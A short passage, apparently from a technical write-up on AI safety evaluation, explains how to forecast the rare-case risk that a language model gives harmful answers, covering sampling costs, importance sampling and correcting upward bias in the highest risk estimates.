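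In the worked forecast from 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest risk was 0.07%. A query with that risk would produce no harmful answers in 100 ordinary answers 93% of the time. Measuring all 1,000 queries with 10,000 ordinary answers each would take 10 million answers. Importance sampling with 500 answers per query would take half a million, if it worked as well as it did for Angell and colleagues.

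Errors in the measured risks would still affect the fitted tail. Doubling a risk of 0.07% raises Jones and colleagues' score by 0.10, half the tail scale in that forecast. The highest estimates are also more likely to be too high than too low, because random errors help put them at the top. Before fitting the tail, the evaluator can reduce this bias by drawing new answers to the highest-ranked queries and re-estimating the queries' risks from those answers alone.
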